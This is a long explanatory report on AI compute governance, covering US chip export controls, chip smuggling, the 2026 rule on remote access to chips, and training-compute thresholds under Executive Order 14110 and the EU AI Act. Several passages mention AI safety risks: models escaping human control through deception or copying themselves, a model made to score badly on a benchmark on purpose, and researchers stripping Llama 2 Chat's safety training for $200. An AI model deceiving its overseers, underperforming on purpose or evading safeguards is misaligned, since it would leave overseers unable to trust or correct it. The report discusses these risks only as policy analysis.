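The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment and is much closer to what Khan and Flynn had proposed. The United States would first negotiate with the allies that make the machines, then apply its own controls to foreign companies' sales. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports that the later text instead requires American permission for this servicing, a concession to the toolmakers. Khan and Flynn had assumed in their forecast that the servicing would stop.

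The Senate's defence bill included both measures, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House had contributed remote-access text to the AI Overwatch Act and officials had given technical advice on the Match Act, but the administration had endorsed neither. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed the bill.

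## Closing the ways round: smuggled chips and rented computing

A chip's owner can keep everyone else from using it, which was the early argument for governing compute. But a government that controls exports has to work through many owners, some of them abroad. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can have someone in another country buy them and ship them to China, which breaks US law. It can also rent chips that stay abroad, which many companies believed was legal until November 2026.

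### Smuggled chips

After the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures cannot show how many of those chips went on to China, because these countries were also building data centres, many of them to serve Chinese customers.

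The best-known estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press investigations, traders' claims and online listings.

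How much smuggling matters depends on where the true number of chips falls in that range. If the chips were all H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 140,000 would take about 21 days. No single developer is likely to have had 140,000, because smuggled chips go to many buyers. A large training run also needs its chips linked by fast networks.

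In July 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Assuming $60,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that is about 17,000 chips, or half the quarterly rate implied by the think tank's median. The two figures are compatible but not fully independent, because both depend on what journalists could learn about a secretive trade.

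Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. That November, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China through other countries. The prosecutors alleged that 400 A100s had reached China and that investigators had stopped two further shipments. That is about 0.3% of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024.

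In March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced a far larger case, charging three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that about $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025. At $60,000 a chip, $510 million would buy about 8,500 chips. If the allegation is correct, a single scheme could move nearly as many chips in weeks as the lowest estimate for all of 2024.

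BIS has few people to look for such schemes, with only a few hundred employees for all dual-use exports. The Center for a New American Security found that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. These officers visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes a "redoubled focus on enforcement" in 2025 and early 2026, but prosecutions usually begin after the chips have left. Location verification, which checks that a chip is still in the country to which its export was licensed, could reduce the need for visits.

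The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would reward people who report violations, who could receive 10% to 30% of any fine their evidence led to. Large shipments involve salespeople, freight agents and data-centre technicians, so rewards may uncover schemes that one travelling officer would miss. They would work less well against a foreign shell company with no assets from which the United States could collect a fine. The bill was not among the three chip measures that Tim Scott agreed in December 2026 to include in the defence bill.

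### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

US export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre sends its program and data there and receives the results, but the chips do not move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

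Chinese companies made heavy use of this arrangement. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

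Renting out computing power leaves a government more control than selling chips, because the provider can cut off the service. But a provider cannot refuse a customer it has not identified, and a customer who has finished training a model can keep the weights.

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. This was close to what compute-governance writers had recommended, because its first aim was to let the government see who was renting computing power and what they were training. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training.

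BIS addressed the problem in smaller steps over the next two years. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency's May 2025 guidance told companies to treat training AI models for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. Under the January 2026 policy on H200s, Chinese buyers had to screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register.

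Quartz (2026) reports doubts over whether Chinese AI companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that a licence requirement dating from 2023 covered such purchases anywhere outside the United States. It also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

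Congress tried to extend export-control law to the remote use of controlled technology through the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS had supported it, apparently because the agency thought it needed the extra authority. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule that November.

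### The 12 million TPP limit

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will give Chinese-owned companies access to "significant" computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

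"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore give these customers access to up to 757 H200s before the requirement applies. The National Law Review calculates that, with Nvidia's newer B200, the 334th chip exceeds the limit. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let a company import more than twice as much without a licence. BIS's 2025 guidance had directed attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H200s need only about one megawatt, excluding cooling.

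The limit is also low compared with what a leading AI developer needs. At 40% of their peak speed, 757 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24, enough to train a small model or adapt an existing one. They could also serve a finished model to many users.

Data centres count together towards the limit if they share work over a network as one system. This makes it harder to split a large training run among sites that each stay below the limit. It restricts inference less, because copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data.

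The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts giving Chinese-owned companies more than the permitted amount of computing, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Centres that were already doing so had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they wanted to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not clearly identify which prohibition such a licence would exempt them from.

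BIS expects exporters to obtain a data centre's own checks on who owns or controls the companies it serves. If the centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. So BIS is relying on private companies to do much of the checking that its own staff cannot.

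### Exemptions and the five added countries

No licence is needed for computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Ranking videos on TikTok would seem to qualify, but a system that generates new content does not. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but the same chips could train a language model, so BIS has to trust the reports or find a way to check them.

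The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, but its remote-access limit does apply to American companies' data centres abroad. The National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover Chinese companies renting from US data centres. The 2024 customer-identification proposal, which was aimed at American providers, would have filled part of this gap.

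A separate requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes to China. It applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips, so it is mainly a measure against smuggling. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS can add more countries and has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had already announced that its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

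The remote-access limit is odd given BIS's decisions on sales. BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba for use in China, where the United States has little power over them, but it now required a licence before a data centre in Malaysia could rent 758 to the same company. BIS can still license large rentals, but if it refuses them while approving sales, it will be choosing the option that gives it less control over the chips.

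### Objections from companies and Beijing

BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement from the issuing agency. WilmerHale took the statement as a sign that the government was divided. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed the rule through.

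Lawyers for the affected companies focused on what BIS said about earlier deployments. Since 2023, chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese parent have needed a licence. BIS now said that this requirement had always covered chips in a data centre where such a company rented more than half the computing power, and it advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about the past contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the older advice that providing computing capacity was not an export.

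BIS's authority over future rentals is also uncertain. The agency calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer that needs permission, which avoids regulating computing services directly. But BIS earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, so a challenger could make the obvious argument that the agency thought the law had to change. Passing that bill would remove much of the doubt.

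Data-centre companies face a more immediate difficulty with their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing agreements may not entitle a provider to the customer information that BIS now expects. The rule has already taken effect, although companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

Beijing objected the day after BIS released the rule. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua reported, and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen within days, and The Straits Times'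 *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that their countries' trade truce was set to expire in January.

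## Setting a threshold for training runs

Export controls are meant to keep AI chips away from certain buyers, but they do nothing about the developers, most of them American, who already have plenty of chips. For these companies, governments took up a different part of the early proposals, which was to find out who is training very large models and whether anyone has tested them for dangerous abilities. Such a rule has to state how much training compute a model must use to be covered. The United States set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and the European Union set it at 10^25.

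### Estimating a model's training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. The 6 comes from the two passes training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. In the backward pass, it works out how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those only the active weights count.

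Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold and 38% of the American one. Meta could have calculated this before training began, because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance. Outsiders can calculate it only if the developer publishes both numbers.

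The other method works from the number of chips, how long they ran and the speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the simplest case, a single A100 that would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Suppose a developer has 16,000 H100s and gets 40% of their peak speed. Matching Llama's total would take about 69 days:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 5.9 million seconds

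A cloud provider can make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the model, but it has to guess how busy the chips were. If they ran at 30% of their peak speed for those 69 days, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still between the two thresholds. Errors of this size matter only for models close to a threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that there is no standard way to count training compute, but they think the details matter little while the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold each year.

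Deciding which work to count can make a bigger difference. After pre-training, the main training run, developers adjust a model using smaller sets of examples and ratings of its answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later work usually added about 1% to the total and other companies often repeat it on the same model, which would force regulators to keep recalculating. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act recommends also counting the later work and the computing used to generate artificial training data. The broader European count is probably more realistic now, because the 1% figure dates from 2024 and developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its better answers.

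### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It addresses "dual-use foundation models", which are general models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

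Nobody can apply that definition with confidence to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and supplied temporary ones to use in the meantime:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations
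- for computing clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre with network connections of over 100 gigabits a second

The cluster limit is on computing speed, so it applies to owners of hardware whether or not they are training anything. About 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers would reach it. But the order didn't specify a bit length, and H100s are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so an owner could also read the limit as about 50,000 chips. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster at the limit would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

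Companies developing or planning to develop these models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the work from attack, who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured those weights. They also had to report the results of any red-teaming (organised attempts to find a model's flaws) and what they had done in response. Until the government's standards agency wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to cover tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

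The order did not require companies to get permission to train a model. As Heim and Koessler point out, it did not require them to red-team their models either, though a company that reported no tests would have looked irresponsible to officials.

The reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about industry's ability to support national defence. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order overreached by using a law for supply and production crises to regulate AI. In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024, BIS said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many American companies were developing them and whether the models were reliable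 and secure.

That reasoning works well for questions about cybersecurity but is more strained for tests of whether a model can copy itself, which BIS justified by saying that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who use such models. Still, the act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of industry, so a reporting requirement seems to have had a firmer legal basis than a licensing requirement would have had.

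BIS had already sent a compulsory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. The proposed rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they planned in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

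BIS also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the network speed to 300 gigabits a second, excluded the higher chip speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse data, and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It left biology models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits and that the reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

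BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the revocation as part of the administration's deregulatory approach at the time. Federal reporting had lasted about a year. BIS treated companies' answers as confidential, so the public has little evidence of what officials learned. State legislators later put the order's 10^26 threshold into their own laws.

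### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds more for those whose models pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

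The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or it becomes clear that a planned model will. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

Because the act sets a presumption, the Commission does not have to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, but the provider can try to show that it is not. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the additional duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users. The act therefore treats the threshold as strong evidence rather than a strict boundary, but Heim and Koessler expected it to matter most in practice because the other criteria for classifying a model are vague.

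| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Threshold for biology models | More than 10^23 operations | None |
| Main duties | Reports on training, security and test results | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Way to contest the classification | None in the reporting section | The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk |
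| Way to cover models below the line | Change the technical conditions | Designate the individual model |
| General models above the line in July 2024 | None officially reported | Inflection-2 by its developer's account; GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others by estimate |

Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, stricter duties should go with a higher threshold, so that expensive obligations apply to few companies. The two laws did the opposite, since the European threshold was a tenth of the American one but carried heavier duties. Providers can contest the classification, which partly offsets this, but they have to assemble evidence first.

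Both governments relied on developers to report their own figures. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that neither government had an independent technical way to check them.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy had included a justification for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over another number. The reporting section of the American order gives no reason for its threshold.

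The idea of tying scrutiny to training compute came at least partly from academic work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, credits it to several papers, including one that Markus Anderljung and others published in 2023. That paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold a few months before the same number appeared in the order. This makes it a likely source, though it does not establish who put the number into the order. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, scholars, AI companies and governments all supported training-compute thresholds. The European number came out of closed negotiations in late 2023, so its author is harder to identify.

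The capability frontier at the time explains much of the difference between the European and American thresholds. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold is half that figure, and the American one is five times as high. Heim and Koessler distinguish between a threshold above the frontier, which covers only models larger than any so far, and one at the frontier, which also covers the best existing models. The United States wanted early warning of systems nobody had yet seen, and BIS acknowledged that its limit exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". European legislators wanted to supervise the leading models already on the market.

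Both numbers therefore look like round figures placed on either side of GPT-4, much as BIS had fitted its first chip limits to the A100. Neither marks a point where an experiment found that models become dangerous. People who drafted such rules conceded this in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, calling them an imperfect starting point. Heim and Koessler knew of one model trained on biological data that, according to an outside estimate, had passed the American limit of 10^23 for such models by July 2024.

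High thresholds were also attractive because small developers could not afford to reach them and so would be left alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run and $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run, assuming an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, with the chips running at 40% of peak speed, the figures would be about $125 million and $12.5 million. On either estimate, a university could not afford to reach the American threshold of 10^26, but a well-funded start-up could afford to cross the European threshold of 10^25.

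### The case for a threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wrote their defence after the American order was already in force. They concede that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk. More compute usually reduces a model's loss, lower loss usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk, but every link in this chain is imperfect. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities. The correlation between compute and risk would then be only about 0.5:

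0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

They conclude that a threshold should be used to decide which models to examine more closely, but generally not which safeguards those models need. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model. The test results would then determine the safeguards, and the developer could drop any early precautions that proved unnecessary.

Other regulators already use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess their systemic risks. The threshold gives companies and officials a place to start, though platforms don't become harmful at exactly that size. It is defensible as long as crossing it leads mainly to an assessment.

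Some measures track risk more closely than compute does, but regulators cannot test a model before it is trained or know how many people will use it before it is released. They may need to act before this information is available, for instance to prevent theft of the weights during training. Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could deliberately make its model score badly on a particular benchmark without weakening it much, but using less compute with the same techniques generally produces a less capable model.

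The burden falls on few companies. Belfield expected only a handful to be capable of frontier training runs in the following years, and each of them only once or twice a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the policy mainly with evidence that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. This supports using compute to find the most capable models, but it doesn't show whether those models are dangerous, so models above the threshold also need to be tested.

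KSL reported that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 FLOP. The American order would have let a company train that model as long as it told the government, so his question would be a serious objection to a ban but not to the order. KSL also described 10^26 as the number of calculations per second rather than the total for a training run. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100s, so readers who took the description literally would have thought the threshold was much further out of reach than it was.

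### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops language models, and Cohere gave policymakers similar arguments in *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company had a commercial interest in how governments set these thresholds, but anyone can check the evidence behind the objections.

Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The number of weights exaggerates this gap, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. With about 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, the formula gives:

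Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Falcon has over 22 times as many weights as the smaller model but used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's argument, since the smaller model performed better with about a fifth of the compute. But both models are below 10^25 FLOP, so the example shows that compute is a poor way to rank middling models and is weaker evidence about those at the frontier.

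Hooker also argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. A threshold set too low would make regulators examine many harmless models, and one set too high would have no practical effect. Heim and Koessler agree that the uncertainty is large. It seems to weaken the case for the European threshold more than the American one. The European threshold was set among existing models, so it should rest on some evidence that models just above it deserve more attention than those just below, and neither side of the debate supplied much. The American threshold was set above every existing model, so it needs only the premise that no one has yet examined anything so large.

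Some harms come from models far below either threshold. Hooker points to toxic text and to models that memorise private information from their training data. Heim and Koessler reply that other rules should deal with such harms whatever a model's size, as the AI Act does with its copyright and documentation duties for all general-purpose models. This is a good answer in Europe, but the United States had no comparable federal law to cover many of the models below the order's reporting threshold.

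Hooker was also right that the definitions were vague. The order did not state whether a chip's multiply-accumulate step counts as one operation or two. A developer whose run took 1.5 × 10^26 operations by the usual convention of two per step could have counted each step once and claimed a total of about 7.5 × 10^25, which was below the limit. BIS's proposed rule would have closed this gap by counting two operations per step. It would also have counted fine-tuning as part of training.

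As an alternative, Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to catch a fixed percentage of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A fixed threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A moving threshold would keep the workload steady, but a developer planning a training run could not know where the threshold would be, because that would depend on what its competitors released. A model would also drop out of scope once enough larger ones appeared, even though it could still cause as much harm as before. The American order and the AI Act set a fixed number but gave officials the power to change it.

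### A false alarm and a miss

Inflection-2 is a plausible false positive for the EU's compute threshold. Inflection, an American start-up, announced the model in November 2023 and reported about 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Heim and Koessler list it as the only model available in the EU that had officially crossed the threshold by July 2024. But Inflection presented the model as second to GPT-4. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so on a strict reading, a second-place model might not qualify.

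If the act's duties had applied at the time, Inflection would have had to notify the Commission and begin testing, or argue that its model posed no systemic risk. Either course would have cost money, but probably little compared with the roughly $12.5 million it would cost to rent the chips for such a run. Under a law that banned models above the threshold, the same mistake would have blocked the product.

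Specialised biology models show how a threshold can miss something. Imagine a developer who trains a model with 3 billion weights on a trillion tokens of protein sequences, chosen to make it good at designing harmful proteins:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the American limit for biology models and about 0.2% of the European threshold, which applies only to general-purpose models. Renting the chips would cost about $22,500, assuming $1.80 an hour and 40% of peak speed. AlphaFold 2 had already shown that a biology model of modest size can be extremely good at one task.

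A lower limit would cover this model, but also much ordinary research. Even a run at the existing limit of 10^23 operations would cost only about $125,000 in rented chips, which many university laboratories can afford. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit such tools at all, because data quality matters much more to their capabilities and researchers have not established scaling laws for them.

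*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a general-purpose model below the training threshold might match those above it if someone spends far more computing on each answer, for instance by having the model work through a problem at length. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Counting this computing toward the threshold would be awkward, because a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it.

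Heim and Koessler say that improvements after training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold. They expect larger models to gain from the same techniques, so that the ranking of models stays much the same. A stable ranking is reassuring for regulators who want to watch the best models, but less so for those who want to catch every model that can help someone make a weapon, because a smaller model does not need to be the best to do that. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten when setting a threshold, in case developers find better ways to improve models after training. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms.

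## Keeping thresholds in law after the federal order was revoked

Federal reporting on large training runs ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. But the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP was already in statute, and within a year California and New York had written the order's 10^26 figure into law. Like the order, these laws let a company train a large model without asking permission, but they attach duties to it. Those duties depend on which compute the developer has to count, what it does with the model and, in the American states, its revenue.

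### Which models the EU rules cover

The lower tier of the AI Act's duties applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a small developer could easily be unsure whether its model qualified.

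The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a compute threshold for general-purpose models. A model probably counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission said it would base its enforcement on the guidelines.

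The draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its smaller example models only for research. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final text also changed the number from a legal presumption to an "indicative criterion", which a developer or the Commission can set aside if the model's abilities indicate otherwise.

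The Commission chose 10^23 to match a passage in the act about models with at least a billion weights. By the usual formula, a model of exactly that size reaches the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

That is slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so a billion-weight model reaches the threshold only if its developer trains it on an enormous amount of data. But at the rental price used earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs only about $125,000, so the lower tier covers many companies that will never train anything close to a frontier model.

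The Commission gives several examples of models that used 10^24 FLOP but fall outside the act's definition because they can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. A specialised protein model would presumably fall outside it for the same reason, even if its designs were dangerous.

### What counts towards the total

Developers count toward the 10^23 threshold only the computing that directly adjusts the model's weights, but for the 10^25 threshold they should follow the act's recital and count nearly everything that improves the model. For example, if a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts toward the 10^25 threshold.

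The European Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training separate models that score the main model's answers. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It does count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the data is publicly accessible.

These distinctions can decide which side of the line a model falls on. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a larger model that uses 400 billion weights for each token. Writing takes two operations per weight:

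Training the new model: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Writing the data: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and most of it comes from generating the data. If the developer made the dataset public, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the model would be well below the threshold. Few companies would give competitors their training data to avoid compliance work, but it is odd for a model's presumed risk to depend on whether its data is public.

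Developers may estimate the total from their chips' running time or from the model's size and data, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed margin. The margin matters only near the threshold, where outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer underestimated by mistake or did so to stay below the threshold.

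### Notifying the Commission

A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model. The Commission treats a provider's later updates as part of the same model, so a model released at 7 × 10^24 FLOP can exceed the threshold a year later through further training.

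This gives European officials the early warning that the American order was meant to provide. A provider's other duties before release are less clear. Most depend on placing a model on the European market, and Orrick found that the guidelines did little to explain which ones apply during development.

A provider that contests its model's classification bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its own safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission accepts that this standard rises over time and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

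In 2023 a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was about level with GPT-4. The provider of a new model trained with that much compute would now have a much better case for exemption. The procedure can therefore correct for an ageing threshold, but only one model at a time and at the provider's expense.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission decided that a company adapting someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

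For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $16 million in chip rental. A company that can't find out the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to qualify and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

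The rule suits the documentation and copyright duties, since a large modification usually involves a lot of new data, but it is a poor measure of danger. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200, and a change of that kind would fall far below the one-third threshold. Two companies could also each add 30% in turn without either crossing it. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risks, so the Commission could still act in such cases if it learned about them.

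### Enforcement since August 2026

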